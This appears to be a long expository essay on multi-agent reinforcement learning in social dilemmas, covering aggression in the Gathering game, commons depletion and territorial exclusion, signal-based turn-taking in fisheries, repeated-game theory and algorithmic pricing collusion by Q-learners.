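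Larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack, which contradicts the general claim. The claim also wrongly describes Gathering as a contest that an agent can lose. An agent in that game earns a reward for its own apples and nothing for having more than its rival.

The narrower claim about Gathering is more accurate. Leibo and colleagues reported that larger networks fired more often, however scarce the apples were. They also suggested treating network size as a measure of cognitive capacity, which encouraged the headlines. But they compared only two network sizes in each game, both tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

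Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* did better, explaining that aiming is harder than picking apples and reporting that larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack. But it also said the agents became more aggressive as the fruit dwindled, which could suggest that they turned on each other during a game. In the study, scarcity varied between environments, and each pair of agents learned in only one of them.

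The agents had the same beam in every version of Gathering, but how much they used it depended on the supply of apples and how long tagged agents were removed. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that the experiments showed nothing and that people who don't want AI agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. He is right that the available actions limit what an agent can learn, and removing the beam would end the tagging. But the presence of the beam can't explain why agents used it more in some versions than in others.

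Later work gives little support to a general link between ability and aggression. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 units in agents that could punish one another. Results with the larger network were more consistent from run to run, and the paper does not report a shift towards defection. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied language-model agents that compete for a resource of limited capacity. More sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depending on the ratio of capacity to population. However, they did harm by overloading the resource, not by attacking rivals.

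*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It simulates populations of more than 60,000 agents that gather food, reproduce and can kill one another. The agents receive no reward. Those that survive and reproduce pass a slightly altered copy of their network to each offspring.

In one of their ocean worlds, vision made attacks less frequent but more accurate. Agents with vision attacked in 1.5 per cent of their steps, against 4.5 per cent for blind agents, but killed about twice as many others per attack. Whether the sighted agents seem more aggressive therefore depends on whether aggression is measured by the number of attacks or by kills per attack. Beam use in Gathering measures the number of attacks, including shots that miss.

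### Other algorithms and larger groups

The later studies discussed here test parts of the 2017 result, but none repeats its full set of apple supplies and removal times with a different learning algorithm. The effect of removal time has the best support, although that support comes from a different kind of learner. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage of an attack, so that a single attack no longer killed, attacks became considerably rarer and less deadly, the population grew, and the agents spent more time moving and eating. Cutting the damage further, to a quarter of the original, made little additional difference. Weak attacks resemble short removals in Gathering because an attacker gains less from each attack in both cases.

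*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Clean Up, where a hit only moves the target to a random starting location. Under every algorithm the paper compares, the agents fired less as training went on and settled at 50 to 100 shots per episode. One would expect this when shooting a rival doesn't remove it from the game. The evidence is weak, however, because agents that start out acting at random fire many pointless shots, and they would probably learn to fire fewer in any game where shooting brings no benefit.

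*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) supports the claim about payoffs. In a two-agent version of Harvest, each agent earned about 0.3 per step when they left each other alone and sometimes waited for apples to grow back. Each earned about 0.06 when they stunned each other and stripped the map. The paper agrees with Leibo and colleagues that the supply and regrowth of apples determine whether such a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the defectors both fought and overharvested, the figures don't show how much of the loss came from fighting. Agents in this version have no facing direction and can tag a neighbour on any side with a single action. If the explanation for the network-size effect is right, a large network should therefore help much less with tagging here, but the payoff comparison doesn't test that.

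Evidence on scarcity itself is more mixed. Perolat and colleagues saw tagging spread in a larger group after the agents had made apples scarce by harvesting them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) used *MAgent*, a platform for simulations with hundreds of agents or more, to study agents that could either eat food or kill others to keep it for themselves. The agents learned to rush to the food and to attack when they came close to one another. This shows that aggression isn't confined to pairs, but the researchers didn't compare different amounts of food in this demonstration.

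*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) does compare populations of different sizes, using a different learning method. With 225 agents, nearly all gathered food peacefully. With 630, those near the food rushed towards it, while those further away formed groups and started killing. Crowding may have made it more valuable to have fewer competitors. However, agents in this game earn a reward of 1 for attacking as part of a group, so an agent that cannot reach any food has a reason to attack even if it never eats the food its victim leaves behind. The Gathering game has no such reward, so it is the cleaner test of whether scarcity alone leads to attacks.

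Scarcity can also change behaviour or outcomes without more fighting. Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Electro-communication and Electro-sensing in Weakly Electric Fish*, trained simulated fish with a policy-gradient method and found that food was shared less equally when it was scarce. The fish could bite each other, but the analysis covers feeding and electrical signals, not how often they bit. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), where the agents' reward functions evolve, more of the prey evolved a preference for being alone when there was less food. An agent can avoid competition by moving away if the map has room, but this helps little in Gathering, where both agents want the same few apples.

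Results with language-model agents don't follow the pattern from Gathering either. Scarcity had mixed effects on performance in *The Energy Society* (2026), and agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) were more aggressive when food was abundant.

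## Depletion, exclusion and inequality in a shared commons

In Gathering, apples grow back however fast the agents pick them, so two greedy agents can fight over the supply but can't destroy it. By contrast, the twelve independent learners in Perolat and colleagues' commons game share a large map and can wipe out the apples for the rest of an episode by overpicking. They can also remove one another with a beam, so they can respond to scarcity by picking less or by driving rivals away.

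### Apples that need neighbours

At each step, an empty site may grow a new apple. The probability depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

A stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps, and the map resets.

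In an idealised patch of ten sites, each close enough to affect all the others, agents get far more apples if they limit their harvest. With nine apples left, the patch grows only 0.1 apples per step on average, because only one site is empty. Growth peaks at 0.5 per step with five apples left and falls to 0.08 with two. Agents that keep the patch at five apples and pick only the new growth get about 500 apples in an episode, while agents that strip it immediately get ten.

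Now suppose the patch is down to its last apple with 500 steps to go. If everybody leaves that apple alone, the patch takes about 30 steps to get back to five apples and then yields about 235 more by the end. A one-twelfth share of those is nearly 20 apples. Even at the study's default discount factor of 0.99, that share is worth about three apples now, while picking the last apple is worth one.

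A selfish agent would therefore leave the last apple if it could count on the other eleven agents to do the same. If it can't, the next agent to come by takes the apple. Perolat and colleagues argue more generally that an agent clever enough to foresee the depletion of a shared resource still can't prevent it by holding back alone.

In the terms used earlier, this is fear without greed. The Schelling diagrams in *SocialJax* show the same pattern in three similar harvest games. An agent does better by showing restraint when all its co-players do, but better by overpicking when some of them overpick.

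### Incompetence, collapse and recovery

In the commons game, an agent hit by the beam leaves the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, the hit itself brings no reward or penalty to either agent.

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve deep Q-learners on an open map and saw three phases. The first, which they call naivety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever they came across. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches, but they were still too clumsy to exhaust the map, and the harvest was close to its peak.

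The second phase, tragedy, began when the agents became good at picking apples. Each harvested as fast as it could. At the worst point of this phase, no apples were left on the map about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random.

Recovery started around episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples are very scarce, tagging a rival saves apples the rival would have taken. Fighting began over the last few apples and then spread to times when apples were more plentiful. Over the same period, the harvest rose to slightly above its original level, and apples lasted through the whole episode.

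The apples recovered because fewer agents were picking them at any one time. If each of the twelve agents spent half its time out of the game, only six would be picking at once, on average. Perolat and colleagues tested this by training agents without the beam. Those agents often cleared the map of apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability score was considerably lower.

The agents were able to learn restraint, since the same kind of learner harvested sustainably when it was alone on a small map. In a group of twelve, though, an agent shares with eleven others the benefit of every apple it leaves unpicked.

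The recovery also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the three phases with deep Q-learning. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The PPO agents reached the tragedy phase and stayed there, even with prolonged training and across a range of settings.

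Caftory and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO learns only from recent behaviour. Once every agent is greedy, all the new experience comes from stripped maps, while a Q-learner's memory may still hold episodes from before the collapse. Another possible reason is that the 2017 agents always took a random action in at least a tenth of their steps. With eight actions to choose from, each agent fired by chance about once every 80 steps. A PPO agent can almost stop firing and never learn what a hit is worth when apples are scarce. The replication doesn't separate these two explanations.

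Caftory and colleagues describe the agents in the third phase as learning to balance immediate reward against preserving the apples. Wu and Silva (*Gossip Agents*, 2026) attribute the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. The run without the beam supports Wu and Silva, because agents that had learned restraint should have kept it without the beam.

### One armed agent, and maps with walls

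An agent that could keep all the others out of part of the map would in effect be the sole owner of that part. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether learners would discover this.

The armed agent learned to patrol a small territory and drive out intruders. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than the others. The eleven unarmed agents shared the rest, which was most of the map, and picked it bare. The result held across repeated runs with different random starting points.

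The armed agent left apples unpicked on land where no other agent was picking, but this restraint didn't require concern for the others, because it could collect those apples itself later. The experiment also doesn't show whether the armed agent made the other eleven worse off, since they might have stripped the whole map if no agent had been armed.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the researchers used walls to change how easy it was to defend a territory. Three maps had identical apples. Each walled region had a single entrance in the first map and two more entrances in the second, while the third map had no walls. A fourth map had single entrances and a richer region, where the apples were closer together and so grew back faster.

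Returns were more unequal on the maps where agents could more easily exclude others. The first agent to learn to defend a region took most of the apples for a long time, even though all twelve started with the same abilities. The other agents eventually caught up on the ordinary single-entrance map, but never did on the map with the richer region. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

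Inequality in these games can also arise without exclusion. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026) used a harvest game in which the beam fines its target instead of removing it. When they rewarded agents for their co-players' gains as well as their own, the group picked more apples, but a single agent got almost all the extra ones.

Walls don't always lead to sustainable harvesting either. *SocialJax* includes an open harvest map, one with single-entrance rooms, and one with two-entrance rooms, each of which takes two agents to guard. Self-interested PPO agents earned average returns of 67, 71 and 69 on the three maps. Agents trained on the group's total reward earned 420, 338 and 342, so the apples could have supported a far larger harvest.

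The walls in *SocialJax* limited the damage that one greedy agent could do among restrained ones. On the open map, a single defector could badly hurt the others by taking the last apple from patch after patch. On the single-entrance map, it took more than one defector to do that much harm, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

The self-interested agents' failure fits the finding that PPO agents don't recover from the tragedy phase. The failure may also occur because the main training runs in *SocialJax* use one network for all the agents, which makes it harder for one to become a guard while the others learn to stay away.

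### Is a commons saved by exclusion cooperative?

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare policies after 3,000 episodes, separating those that tag other agents with the beam from those that don't. An agent earned more by tagging, however many of the others tagged, so the only equilibrium is for all twelve agents to tag. But the group did best with five taggers and seven non-taggers.

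The group does best with five taggers, probably because some tagging helps the group but too much hurts it. Tagging takes agents out of the game for a while. Without it, too many agents pick at once and the apples run out, but when everybody tags, the agents spend much of their time aiming or out of the game.

However, the five taggers would earn more than the seven non-taggers. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional agent that stopped tagging raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered the non-taggers' returns. The group could make this fair by rotating the two roles, but independent learners have no way to agree on a rotation.

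The diagram also makes it hard to count refraining from tagging as cooperation. Under the strict definition that Willis and colleagues use, the group's total must rise every time another agent cooperates, but in the commons game it falls when an eighth agent stops tagging.

Economists who favour property rights would see the armed agent's territory as a success, because self-interest leads an owner to protect the stock, as it did for the sole owner of the lake. Perolat and colleagues note that lobster fishers have divided their waters into territories, as did people playing a similar game in a laboratory. They also found that agents learned to harvest sustainably more readily in "privatized" zones than elsewhere.

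The fairness objection is that the armed agent did nothing to deserve its territory. It was the only one with a weapon, and on the walled maps the winner was simply the first to learn. Property rights explain why someone should own a patch, but not why it should be that agent or why the others should get nothing. Dividing the map into twelve equal territories would give every agent the same incentive to protect its apples. The walled maps had only four regions for the twelve agents, so exclusive ownership would have left at least eight without a region.

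Human territories also tend to rest on more than force. Perolat and colleagues point out that people who share a resource negotiate, build consensus and take disputes to local officials, while the agents in their study can do none of these things. An agent that stays out of a corner of the map because it gets shot there is only avoiding a loss, whereas a fisherman who respects a boundary because the village agreed on it is cooperating.

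Exclusion can still support cooperation when a group does the excluding. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates groups that own a resource in common and defend its boundary together. Agents that harvest with restraint can survive alongside unrestrained ones, or outcompete them, because outsiders can't take what the group has saved. A commons can therefore be protected without giving it to one owner. These groups change through cultural selection, not reinforcement learning, so the model doesn't show that reward-maximising learners would form them.

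On balance, the recovery in the 2017 game is better described as sustainable than cooperative. The agents didn't give up apples for one another's benefit, and removing the beam brought back the collapse.

### How many agents a commons can support

If crowding causes the collapse, a smaller group should be able to avoid it without any fighting. Willis and colleagues tested group size in Commons Harvest, a related game with six patches of apples. They trained one PPO agent alone and then added others one at a time, up to seven, so the first agent had learned to harvest before it had to share.

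The total harvest was highest with a single agent. With two to four agents, all five training runs ended in good harvests. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples and nothing grew back. In principle, a larger group could have matched the single agent's harvest by picking the same way.

Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to how agents share the loss from overpicking. Suppose leaving an apple leads to 4.5 more apples later, which the agents divide equally. With four agents, each gets 1.125 apples, slightly more than the one it gave up. With five, each gets only 0.9, so it does better to pick the apple now. Adding one agent can therefore make picking now the better choice, even though the apples grow in the same way.

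This change in incentives may not explain the whole effect. The map stayed the same as the group grew, so each agent also had fewer apples available, and there were more chances for someone to take the last apple in a patch by mistake. Separating the two causes would require a supply that grows with the group, as it does in a study of simulated fisheries.

### Taking turns by an arbitrary signal

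In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained groups of up to 64 PPO agents on a model of a commercial fishery. At each step, an agent chooses a fishing effort from 0 to 1. It sees only its own last effort and catch, not the stock or the other agents. The fish reproduce at a rate that depends on how many remain, and the same effort catches fewer fish when the stock is low.

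The researchers then also showed every agent a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and so on. The number was unrelated to the fish and didn't indicate what to do. It worked like a shared calendar, since all the agents saw the same number at the same time.

They varied the natural stock to make the fish more or less scarce. At a supply level of 1, the fish survive even if everyone always fishes at full effort. The stock needed for this grows in proportion to the number of agents, so a supply level of 0.5 means the same amount of fish per agent in a group of any size. The table gives the lowest supply level at which the fish lasted, on average, for at least 450 of an episode's 500 steps.

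| Agents | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the signal, groups of 32 and 64 managed this only at a supply level where they couldn't have wiped out the fish anyway. Larger groups needed more fish per agent, with or without the signal, so group size makes the problem harder even when the resource grows with the group. Danassis and colleagues attribute this mainly to learning, because more agents are experimenting at once and each agent's surroundings change faster.

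Across the settings compared, the signal raised the group's total catch by 258 per cent on average and by up to 3,306 per cent. It widened the range of supply levels at which the fish survived by 46 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent. When fish were scarce, training settled 13 per cent faster on average and up to 53 per cent faster.

The largest percentage gains come from settings where agents without the signal caught almost nothing. In the most extreme case, eight agents wiped out the fish after about 11 steps without the signal, but the fish lasted about 491 steps with it. The agents' total catch rose from 4.7 to 160. When fish were plentiful, the gain was often below 10 per cent, and training with the signal took 14 per cent longer on average.

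The agents used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished when the number was 1 or 3, and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40 per cent effort. In a group of two with a cycle of three numbers, each agent fished on one number and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover. The cycle length didn't have to match the group size. For 32 agents, cycles of 16 to 48 numbers all raised the catch by more than 250 per cent on average.

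A shared signal helps because it lets agents with separate policies coordinate. Without one, an agent can't time its fishing to when the others rest. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating from it alone, and traffic lights are the standard example. The fishing experiment doesn't prove that the learned rotas are equilibria, because an agent that fished out of turn might still have caught more.

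Taking turns can also help when the fish are not at risk of running out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work by the economists Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, who showed that selfish users can earn less than they would by cooperating, even if they never exhaust the resource. In the fishery, at a supply level of 1.1, 64 agents never ran out of fish, but without the signal they kept the stock so low that each unit of effort caught little. With the signal, they caught 59 per cent more.

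The learning algorithm mattered here too, but PPO did better than in the commons game. Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policies when they used deep deterministic policy gradient instead, with or without the signal. They suspect that PPO's limit on the size of each update helps it avoid sudden depletion. The fishery may also be harder to deplete, because the last fish are difficult to catch, while the last apple in a patch is as easy to pick as any other once an agent reaches it.

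The catches were close to equal. Danassis and colleagues measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same and 1/n when one of n agents gets everything. The index stayed above 0.97 in every setting, with and without the signal, so the signal doesn't explain the equality. A more likely reason is that no agent in the fishery can keep another from fishing, and equal effort always brings an equal catch. A rota does exclude agents, but only for a few steps at a time, while the owner of a walled orchard can keep the others out for whole episodes.

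## Must reward maximisers defect? The argument premise by premise

Most of the learners described so far overharvested or fought when nothing restrained them. A simple argument says that this was bound to happen:

1. In a social dilemma, restraint costs an agent more than it brings back to that agent.
2. Training finds the behaviour that pays an agent best against the others.
3. Agents trained on their own reward therefore defect.

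The argument holds for the two-round fishery played once, where a greedy agent gets 6 more fish whatever the others do. Both premises become doubtful when the same agents play together again.

### Does restraint cost more than it returns?

Suppose the five agents play the two-round fishery season after season, and the lake starts every season with 100 fish. Each agent shows restraint until somebody is greedy, and is greedy from then on. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let γ be the discount factor from one season to the next.

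An agent that always shows restraint gets 30 fish a season, worth 30/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that turns greedy gets 36 this season and 20 in each later one, worth 36 + 20γ/(1 − γ). Restraint is at least as good when

30/(1 − γ) ≥ 36 + 20γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 30 ≥ 36 − 16γ, so γ must be at least 6/16, or 0.375. If γ is the chance of another season, restraint yields at least as much expected reward as greed when that chance is at least 37.5 per cent. The threat is also credible, because an agent surrounded by greedy neighbours does best by being greedy.

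*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* reaches the same formula for two Q-learners that can each give up c to provide the other with a benefit b: grim trigger is stable if γ exceeds c/b. In the fishery, an agent gives up 6 fish by showing restraint and gains 16 when its four neighbours do the same.

The punishment doesn't have to last for ever. Under win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, an agent shows restraint if everyone did the same thing last season and is greedy otherwise. An agent that is greedy once gains 6 fish that season but gets 10 fewer the next, when everyone is greedy, and then restraint returns. Restraint is the better choice if 10γ > 6, or γ > 0.6. Agents must be more patient than under permanent punishment because this punishment is milder.

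A defender of the argument can reply that real interactions end. If everyone knows which season is the last, greed is the best choice in that season. Nothing an agent does in the second-to-last season can then change what happens in the last, so greed is best there too, and so on back to the first season. This reply is correct, but it requires agents to know when the interaction ends. A policy that doesn't observe how much time is left can't switch to greed just before the end.

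Another reply is that a greedy agent may be able to leave its victims and start again with strangers. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, studied pairs that follow an agreed sequence of moves and go back to its beginning whenever their moves differ. Cooperation can survive only if the sequence opens with some mutual defection, which they call a hazing period and which a cheat has to repeat each time. With the fishery's payoffs and very patient agents, one season of mutual greed is enough, since an agent that cheats every second season averages 28 fish a season and one that stays and cooperates gets 30. The paper models populations that copy successful strategies, so it doesn't show that independent learners would discover this strategy.

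Defectors can also be punished by the decline of a shared resource, even if agents cannot see or remember what the others did. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses a public good with a prosperous and a degraded state. The group's contributions are multiplied by a factor, which is higher in the prosperous state, and split equally. Each defector makes a shift from the prosperous state to the degraded one more likely, and the group recovers only when everyone contributes. If the factors are 4 and 2, contributing in both states is stable for a group of five when the discount factor is above 0.5. For a group of six, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

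The claim that an agent loses more than it gains by showing restraint is therefore true of a single encounter but often false of a long relationship, although even then cooperation isn't inevitable.

### The folk theorem

Repeating the game adds many equilibria, most of them neither fully cooperative nor fully greedy. By the folk theorem, as Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) state it in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a long enough game has a Nash equilibrium for nearly any individually rational payoff. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least what the agent could guarantee itself against hostile co-players. In the fishery, that minimum is 20 fish a season, because an always-greedy agent never gets less.

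Suppose some agents are always greedy, and the rest show restraint for as long as none of their own number breaks ranks. If one does, everyone is greedy from then on. The same calculation as before gives the discount factor at which this arrangement holds:

| Agents always greedy | Greedy agent's catch per season | Restrained agent's catch per season | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 0.375 |
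| 1 | 36 | 26 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 28 | 18 | impossible |
| 4 | 24 | 14 | impossible |
| 5 | 20 | – | any |

With two greedy agents, for example, the other three each get 22 fish a season. Each could get 28 for one season by being greedy too, but would then get 20 in every later season, so if they are patient enough, they accept the 22. Three greedy agents are too many, because the other two would each get 18 fish and can secure 20 by themselves.

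Five agents that all maximise perfectly could therefore end up sharing equally, supporting one or two permanent free-riders, or emptying the lake every season. We can't infer which from the fact that they maximise. Nor can we infer that the outcome will be fair, since an agent in an unfair equilibrium can't do better while the others keep to it. Universal greed is an equilibrium at every discount factor, but anyone who still expects defection has to argue that training leads there.

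### Why learners miss cooperative equilibria

There are good reasons to think reward maximisers often defect. A greedy agent gets its 6 extra fish at once, while the loss is spread over later seasons. Q-learning passes information about later rewards back one step at a time, so the agent has to learn that the season after a greedy harvest is worth less before it can lower its estimate of the greedy harvest itself.

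It also has to learn this from co-players that are changing. In an early test of how much that matters, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) paired Q-learners with tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, and with other Q-learners. All the learners tested learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had difficulty against another learner, which kept adapting and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents did best when they saw a longer history, stored their estimates in a table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

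This contrast is strong evidence that the problem is the moving target described earlier, not the algorithm's ability to find a best response.

An agent may also keep meeting different partners. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) put 32 deep Q-learners in networks where each played only its neighbours and saw the opponent's last move. An agent that cooperated lost one unit and gave its partner five, so the stakes favoured cooperation, and a discount factor of 0.99 made the agents patient. In random networks with more than a fifth of the possible links, most runs still ended in complete mutual defection. This outcome was generally less common in sparser networks, where agents had fewer partners.

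Exploration causes a different problem, because co-players can't tell a random act of greed from a deliberate one. Suppose each of the five fishers picks one of its two actions at random in a tenth of the seasons. Each then makes a random greedy catch 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of them does so in about 23 per cent of seasons. Under grim trigger, restraint would last four or five seasons on average before an accident ended it for good. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers after a season of general greed. In simulations for *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, two Q-learners reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift, while grim trigger became unstable when agents valued the future highly and explored little.

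Finally, a group that is already greedy can't reach restraint one agent at a time. The first agent to try gets 14 fish instead of 20, and if its neighbours don't respond, it learns only that restraint reduces its catch. Learners that each test small changes alone may therefore never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even if it would be better for everyone.

### One policy-gradient step towards defection

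Policy-gradient learning shows this pull most clearly. Take a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 4 if it defects against a cooperator, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates with a defector. The agent keeps a score for each action, and its chance of cooperating is

x = e^(score for C) / (e^(score for C) + e^(score for D)).

The two scores start equal, so x is 0.5. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives the update for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. If the agent cooperated, its score for C changes by the learning rate times the reward times (1 − x). If it defected, its score for C falls by the learning rate times the reward times x. The score for D moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

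With a learning rate of 0.1 and a partner that also cooperates half the time, four outcomes are equally likely:

| Agent | Partner | Reward | Change in the agent's score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | +0.15 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | −0.20 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −0.05 |

On average, the score for C falls by 0.025 and the score for D rises by 0.025, so the chance of cooperating falls from 50 per cent to about 48.8 per cent. A single round of mutual cooperation would have raised that chance, but over many rounds the larger rewards for defecting lower it. If the partner takes the same step, both agents end up worse off, as in the fishery, with each one's expected reward dropping from 2 to about 1.98.

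Russell and colleagues prove that, on average, a whole population of such learners converges to pure defection from any starting mix of policies. This holds whether agents keep the same partner throughout an episode or get a new one every round. Keeping the same partner doesn't help, because each policy in the proof is a single probability of cooperating, so an agent can't respond to what its partner just did.

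The proof solidly supports the argument when agents have no memory and nothing else links their choices to how they are treated later. Russell and colleagues also show that cooperation can rise when pairs stay together only if both partners cooperate, provided the population starts out varied enough.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

The best-known evidence that defection is not inevitable comes from economics. Two sellers do well if they cooperate with each other by charging a high price, but each can gain by defecting, which here means undercutting the other.

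Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each seller chose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, and could base its choice on both sellers' prices from the previous period. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers chose prices entirely at random at first, and this exploration gradually died out. They couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to collude.

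The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0 is the profit at the equilibrium of a single round and 1 is the profit under full collusion. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each, average profit was between 0.70 and 0.90, and it was about 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely. Learning was slow, taking 850,000 periods on average at the middle of the grid. With three or four sellers, profits were lower but still well above the competitive level.

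Calvano and colleagues argue that this is collusion in the full sense, because punishment sustains it. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. In about half the sessions, each seller's policy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed. The effect of patience roughly matched the repeated-game calculation. Grim trigger needs a discount factor of about 0.4 in this market, and at 0.35 the profit measure had fallen to 0.16. Much of that 0.16 could come from rounding, because the list of available prices didn't include the exact competitive price.

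This kind of cooperation harms everyone outside the pair. In the model, the sellers' margin over cost is about 47 per cent at the competitive price and about twice that under full collusion, and buyers pay the difference. The two sellers would still score well on measures such as efficiency and equality, which count only the players' own returns. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) remark in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that economists consider such cooperation harmful, although reinforcement learning researchers usually aim for it.

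### Did the sellers learn to punish?

Later researchers have mostly accepted the high prices and argued about the cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off to observe the finished policies. They reproduced the original pattern. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

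But the sellers reacted in much the same way when the researchers forced a price up, which a rival would have little reason to punish. In nine pairs out of ten, the two policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so the return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of punishment. When the researchers matched the trained sellers with a scripted opponent that would have kept prices high until undercut, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

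The most damaging result is that the trained sellers had an incentive to change their policies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible policy against each seller, allowing for all of that seller's reactions. On average, it earned 17.5 per cent more than the policy the seller's partner had learned. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4 per cent. They think this is compatible with the 2020 finding of near-optimal play. On their reading, Calvano and colleagues tested for a single better move on the usual path, while the gain comes from a longer plan that leaves that path.

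Pairing sellers from different training runs also removed most of the coordination, reducing the price measure from 0.67 to 0.13. If each seller had learned a general strategy of rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, more of the coordination should have survived a change of partner.

The two explanations undermine different premises of the argument. If the sellers punish undercutting effectively, high prices are in each seller's own interest, which undermines the premise that restraint costs more than it returns. If they don't, undercutting would be profitable but the learners never found the right way to do it, which undermines the premise that training reliably finds the best behaviour. The newer evidence favours the second explanation, at least for these simple learners. Their cooperation would then be fragile, since a more capable optimiser could exploit it.

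The dispute also concerns how the algorithms explore. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work in which sellers that learned only from the prices they charged stayed close to monopoly prices. Sellers that also updated their estimates for other prices, using the profit each would have earned, priced competitively. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports another study in which Q-learners with enough exploration showed no collusion.

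It is unclear how far any of this applies to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much. But Bertrand and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins only when several competitors had adopted it, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that pricing agents built on language models have also learned collusive strategies. The mechanism may not matter much to buyers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that high prices cause the harm, whatever policies produce them.

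### When independent learning converges to cooperation

Theory is better than simulation at explaining why learners sometimes cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes results in which two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending only on the learning rate and the discount factor. Recent proofs identify some of the conditions behind such differences.

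Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Their agents remember one round and learn by self-play, here meaning that both players use and update a single table of estimates. The starting estimates have to be optimistic, meaning higher than experience will justify.

An example with two players, the fishery's four payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8 shows how this works. Mutual greed for ever is worth 100, and mutual restraint for ever is worth 150. Suppose that, after a round of mutual greed, the table values greed at 120 and restraint at 110. After mutual restraint, it values greed at 135 and restraint at 130. Greed has the higher value in both cases, so the agents begin by always defecting. With no exploration, learning then goes through three stages:

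1. Both agents are greedy round after round, and the estimate for greed sinks from 120 towards 100. When it drops below 110, they switch to restraint after mutual greed.
2. They now alternate between mutual restraint and mutual greed. Experience pulls down the estimate for greed after mutual restraint until it falls below 130.
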